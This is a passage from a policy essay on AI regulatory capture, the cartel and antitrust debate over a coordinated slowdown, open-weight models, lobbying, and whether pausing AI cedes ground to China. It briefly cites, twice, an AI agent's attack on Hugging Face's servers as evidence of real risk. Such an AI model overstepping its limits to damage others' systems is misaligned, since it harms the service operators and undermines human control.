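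The critics could reply that large companies opposed these bills only because they wanted a federal law they could shape. OpenAI did argue that the federal government should handle AI safety. But this reply makes the theory hard to test, because both support for a bill and opposition to it would then count as signs of capture.

### What researchers have found

Little research addresses the question directly. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but did not approach anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI. They counted industry influence as capture only if it had led to a policy that harmed the public interest.

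Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. The possibility of companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those three experts doubted that it mattered much. One, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other said that AI companies were not yet trying to build such barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. Anthropic's products, at least, have since become so. A former congressional staffer described a subtler tactic, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to pay to match them.

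Most interviewees did not think that capture had already happened in the United States, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies' complaints about capture are sincere, and cite Andreessen and LeCun as examples. The sample of seventeen interviews is small, and it reflects what well-placed people believed when there was little AI law. But if large companies had been pushing hard for rules against start-ups, more than three of the interviews would probably have touched on it.

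In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles dated from around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common argument used to justify capture was that regulation stifles innovation. Alarm about extinction, which Ng had called the lobbyists' weapon, was not among the three most common. The numbers partly reflect what journalists chose to write about, and the study does not measure how much capture there is.

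Some opponents of a central AI regulator doubt that large technology companies would use it to shut out start-ups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against such a regulator but calls technology companies "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for protection from competition in recent decades. Its greater concern is that schools, lawyers, health care companies and other established groups might use a regulator to hold AI back.

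### The cartel argument of 2026

When the heads of the leading laboratories began asking for a slower pace in September 2026, critics accused them of acting like a cartel. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to make less of a product or to make it more slowly. Each laboratory spends billions to keep up with the others. If they all slowed down together, they could save much of that money and keep their places in the market, while customers waited longer for better models.

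David Sacks, who dared the laboratories to slow down without the government's help, also told them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Amodei had asked for less than Sacks implied. For antitrust reasons, he wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" the laboratories' discussions. Some people well to Sacks's left are also suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

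Anthropic has since partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying its next model without waiting for permission. A longer delay would be harder to manage alone, because customers would move to competitors that kept going. But wanting to hold back only if the others do is as typical of companies in a cartel as of those in a sincere safety agreement. The terms of a deal would be better evidence of its purpose. An agreement to finish certain safety tests before training a larger model is easy to defend if outsiders can check it and newcomers can join on equal terms, but one that also covered prices or customers would be a cartel.

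Sacks also attacked the proposed checks, saying that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Karpf (2026) shares the worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, although he wants more regulation. He expects evaluators with desks at Anthropic to apply for jobs there if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them do. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

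Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but also that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules itself, whereas Sacks would let the companies decide whether to slow down. The danger of capture is therefore a reason to be careful about who supervises the laboratories, but it isn't by itself a reason to leave them unsupervised.

At a Reuters event in September, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous" and warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). He objected in particular to people close to the two companies paying outside groups to campaign for stricter rules. His criticism is harder to dismiss as a competitor's jealousy because he has invested in Anthropic, an investment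 he said he was proud of.

### Open-weight models

Size thresholds do little to settle the dispute over open-weight models. Meta is large enough to exceed almost any threshold, and a law that stopped it from publishing its models would also hurt every start-up that builds on them.

In his November post, LeCun claimed that Amodei had campaigned against open models since GPT-2, a 2019 model, so that "he would stay in control". According to Faisal, LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress. Amodei warned in that testimony that nobody can monitor or recall a model once its weights are public.

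In response, Amodei wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The company wants compulsory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of someone else's.

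The denial is fair but incomplete, because a rule that treats every developer alike can still act as a ban for some. Suppose a test finds that a model can help people make a biological weapon. Anthropic can block those requests on its own servers, watch for people who evade the block, and withdraw the model if necessary. A developer that publishes its weights can't do any of this reliably, because users can remove the safeguards on their own machines. A law requiring effective safeguards could therefore allow the closed model but rule out the open one.

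LeCun is therefore right that Anthropic's proposal could keep some open models off the market, and Anthropic would gain customers if it did. But someone with no stake in Anthropic would reasonably support the same rule if they thought the weapon was a real danger. Whether the rule amounts to regulatory capture depends on how dangerous the models are.

### Accelerationists' own lobbying

Investors who oppose AI rules also spend heavily to get the laws they want. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz wrote that large companies use regulation "to pull the rope ladder up behind them". The two investors promised to support politicians who help start-ups and oppose those who don't, regardless of their party or their views on other issues.

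Their firm later helped found Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Birhane and colleagues put its pledges at "tens of millions of dollars". Its backers announced more than $100 million when it launched in August 2025. They included Greg Brockman, who 15 months later co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence, and Lonsdale, who now objects to outside groups on the other side. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI rules.

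According to Leicht's *Failing the Future* (2026), accelerationists mainly demanded a moratorium on state AI laws with no federal law to replace them, and also pushed for liability shields in Illinois. Leading the Future's early targets included Alex Bores, the politician behind New York's AI safety law. By April, Leicht thought the attacks had raised Bores's profile and brought him donations, so the spending may have achieved little.

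A moratorium on regulation or a liability shield can be as valuable to an investor as a licence is to a large laboratory. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, applies Yandle's theory to deregulation as well as regulation. In this version, the Baptists sincerely believe in open software and free enterprise, and the bootleggers are investors whose companies would avoid compliance costs. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names the tactic of crying "regulatory capture" to defeat a regulation.

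### Why motives do not settle the matter

Amodei would profit from some of the rules he wants, and Andreessen would profit from having none, but either of them could still be right. The most that a motive can do is make a person's word worth less. In terms of probability, a warning changes the odds of danger like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

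If Amodei would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, his warning is not evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. Likewise, Andreessen's reassurances are not evidence either way if he would offer them regardless. Learning more requires evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, such as what an agent did to Hugging Face's servers or which companies lobbied against SB 1047.

Andreessen accepts this in principle. Just after calling the bootleggers venal, he writes that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives". Erickson's column accuses Anthropic of a well-orchestrated campaign for regulatory capture, but he discloses at the end that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of it. His claim that audits cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than they cost a large company is still correct, unless the law exempts the start-up.

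## Does pause advocacy give ground to China?

At the end of his June 2023 essay, Andreessen says that "probably the scariest" risk of AI is that China, rather than the United States and its allies, will dominate the technology. In his view, the Chinese Communist Party sees AI purely as a way to control people. He expects it to spread that use abroad through the 5G networks it powers, its Belt and Road loans, and apps such as TikTok. Andreessen wants the West to build AI as fast as it can, and takes his strategy, "We win, they lose," from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union.

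China's government uses AI for large-scale surveillance, but it also regulates AI quite strictly. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) mentions Chinese rules to protect children, restrictions on deepfakes, and a court ruling that companies can't replace workers with AI. A government can have such rules and still be dangerous if it leads in AI.

Ng made a more practical objection in March 2023, soon after the pause letter appeared. He wrote that only governments could realistically stop every team from scaling up its language models, and he thought it would be terrible policy if they did. A government can only stop teams on its own territory, so competition between countries makes a pause even harder.

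Critics were still arguing for speed in 2026. In a June conversation, *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), Andreessen said that America could still lead, and that regulation and poor infrastructure were bigger obstacles than the technology. Three days after Amodei's September essay, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI developers use, advised, "Run as fast as you can." According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quotes the Guardian, he thought new rules were unnecessary because companies could hold back a product until they knew it was safe. Holding back products would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and neither would LeCun's rule about regulating only products.

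### From a campaign to a lost lead

These are arguments against slowing down. A campaign for a pause gives ground to China only if it leads to a policy that slows American developers without binding Chinese ones. Chinese developers must also keep up their pace, and the lead that America loses must matter.

The 2023 letter did not change policy, so America lost no ground to China that way. A failed campaign could still slow development in other ways, such as by persuading researchers to quit or helping local opponents block a data centre. It could also lead a company to hold back voluntarily. Anthropic's six-week delay might be an example, although Amodei rejects a pause.

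That delay will probably make little difference. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown. If Verdon is right that the "doomers" set off the AI boom, their campaigning may even have lengthened America's lead.

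Whether losing a lead to China matters depends on what the lead is in. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in the best models would produce military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should matter so much less than that advantage.

The usual answer is that AI may soon improve itself, turning a small lead into one that nobody can close, so a few months could matter enormously. Bauschard replies that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else, there is little reason to assume that the United States will still control it. The China argument and the safety argument are therefore most urgent in the same situation.

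### How much lead a pause would use up

If American developers stop and Chinese developers don't, then:

lead left = *L* − *P* × *r*

Here *L* is America's lead in months, *P* is the length of the pause in months, and *r* is China's pace during the pause as a share of its normal pace.

Suppose America is eight months ahead (*L* = 8) and pauses for six. If China continues at its normal pace (*r* = 1), the lead shrinks to two months. If China slows to half that pace (*r* = 0.5), the lead shrinks to five months. China catches up only if the pause lasts longer than *L* / *r*, which is eight months in the first case and 16 in the second.

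Chinese developers learn a good deal from the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Hyams concludes that Chinese companies move mainly at the pace of American ones and would probably slow down if the American companies did. He sits on the board of a political committee that supports AI rules, but his reasoning doesn't depend on that.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the progress China can make with its own chips, talent and data from the progress that depends on what it gets from America, including through distillation, chip smuggling and espionage. If American progress stopped, China could still advance with its own resources, but much of the progress that depends on America would eventually stop.

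A Chinese developer that is eight months behind, though, would still have eight months of American work to learn from when a pause began. China's pace might therefore stay close to normal for most of a six-month pause and fall only as its models caught up with American ones. This makes 0.5 look optimistic for a short pause. It also suggests that a longer pause might end nearer to a tie than to a large Chinese lead, since catching up by imitation is easier than overtaking.

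*r* could also rise above 1 if Nvidia sold China the chips that American laboratories no longer needed, or if Beijing saw an opportunity and spent more.

Pacing, which means slowing development instead of stopping it, would use up less of the lead than a pause. If American developers work at a share *s* of their normal pace for a period *P*, and China works at a share *r* of its own, the lead left is *L* − *P* × (*r* − *s*), where *L* is the lead at the start. Six months at half speed would shorten the lead by three months if China didn't slow at all, and wouldn't shorten it if China also slowed by half.

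### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of the American lead vary. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of American export controls, China's still maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

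China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, but its figure doesn't contradict the others, because a model many months behind the leader can score almost as well on a test where models come close to full marks.

How much China has caught up since 2023 depends on how the gap is measured. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the best American model beat the best Chinese one by 17.5 percentage points on a common exam for language models at the end of 2023, and by 0.3 points a year later. Measured in time, the gap has not closed in the same way. The research group Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The estimates from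 late 2026 fall within that range.

China lags in AI mainly because it has limited access to advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor within America's control. Anthropic later cited an analysis projecting that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, would have only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

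Chinese laboratories are less far behind than their limited computing power would suggest. Anthropic says this is because they smuggle chips, use American ones in foreign data centres, and distil American models. Open publication has helped too. In 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI built its first large model on the design of Llama, which Meta had published. Chinese engineers have also made good use of the chips they have, so copying explains only part of their progress.

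If *r* were 1, a six-month American pause would put China two months ahead with an initial American lead of four months, Mozilla's figure, but would leave America three months ahead with an initial lead of nine. A unilateral six-month pause would therefore risk losing the lead, and a pause of several years would almost certainly lose it.

### What Beijing and Washington said

In his September essay, Amodei did not ask America to give up any lead. He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, and to stop smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called this "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering".

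Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead, which is a fair description of Amodei's plan. Li Yuhua (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, compared the offer of a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li expected American tests and monitoring to become the international standard and limit China's ability to catch up.

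The evidence from September supports the critics' view that China won't slow down just because an American asks, but it is weaker evidence of what China would do if offered equal terms. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thinks Beijing's position may well change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Some Chinese officials are already worried for other reasons. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, argued that AI threatens the party's rule and called for more control.

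Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. Trump repeated that slowing down would only benefit China, and called the concern about AI a "hoax" and the push for a slowdown a "sick conspiracy". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instincts were right.

Trump's opposition makes an American pause less likely, which reduces the harm that campaigning for one could do by letting China gain on the United States. Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time either.

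His administration did talk to China, however. On 26 September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reported that they also planned November talks on AI's risks and benefits. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These steps fall far short of an agreement to slow down, but they go further than Andreessen's plan allowed.

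### Slowing down without falling behind

Amodei accepts much of the China argument. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, he agreed that China would jump ahead if America simply slowed down. He wanted to use export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years, and then spend six months of it on safety. By the formula above, America would be 18 months ahead even if China never slowed.

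America does not have a two-year lead over China to use up in a slowdown. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington closes the loopholes in its controls, and describes the task as largely one of not "squandering our advantage". But the controls that would make a slowdown safer for America are also what Beijing objects to most, which makes the global agreement that Amodei wants harder to reach.

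Some of his proposals would fit within a shorter lead. In November he suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If America alone adopted the rule and China kept its pace, the first delay would use up half of a four-month lead, and the second would use up most or all of it.

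The AI Futures Project wants to go much further. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China would last, so the United States would need a deal with China. He proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiating very hard. If China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

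A pause that ends if talks with China fail answers Andreessen better than a call for America to stop indefinitely, but it still depends on good timing. If America had an eight-month lead and China did not slow down, negotiators would have less than eight months before China caught up. Arms control treaties have often taken years to negotiate, and China could gain by dragging the talks out.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that goodwill would be enough to get a deal. They argue that China will not sign one that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to get a mutual deal. If they are right, America can't both keep its whole lead and get an agreement.

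Each side would also have to verify that the other was keeping its word. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace the automation of AI development. Singer says that the science of verification is still at an early stage and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Other opponents of the China argument say that talk of a race causes some of the danger. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea of a race took hold in Washington, alongside large government contracts for companies such as Palantir and Scale AI. The Biden administration's policy of containing China came partly from the belief that the first country to reach human-level AI would dominate permanently.

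Chinese and American AI developers can each cite fear of the other as a reason to keep building. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own skills within a year. He regrets this but says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would build the models anyway. He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

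The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles when the United States was in fact well ahead, and the scare helped to justify building more. But rhetoric doesn't explain all of the competition over AI. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it would probably want powerful AI even if Americans stopped talking about a race.

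### Chip sales and open models

Opposing a pause for fear of China is awkward for anyone who also helps China get chips and models. In January 2026 Trump eased the export ban so that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips in China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes Amodei calling this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". More chips speed up China's AI development whether or not America pauses. Andreessen's essay has a similar problem, because he wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever", and Chinese developers can download an open American model as easily as anyone else.

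The critics do have reasons for letting China use American technology. Andreessen wants American AI to dominate everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself", which requires letting China have it. Huang has long argued that if Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia they will help Huawei to improve, and that America is better off when the world builds on American hardware. Open models can spread American standards in the same way, and American companies can in turn study and run any model that a Chinese laboratory publishes.

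For chips, this answer works only if China stays dependent on American suppliers for longer than it takes to catch up. China's government has strong reasons to end this dependence, and is unlikely to stop supporting Huawei just because Nvidia is selling again. Huawei's small share of computing capacity also suggests that Nvidia's chips would add much to China's current capacity. People who reject a six-month pause because it might shorten the US lead should also consider how much the chip sales will shorten it.
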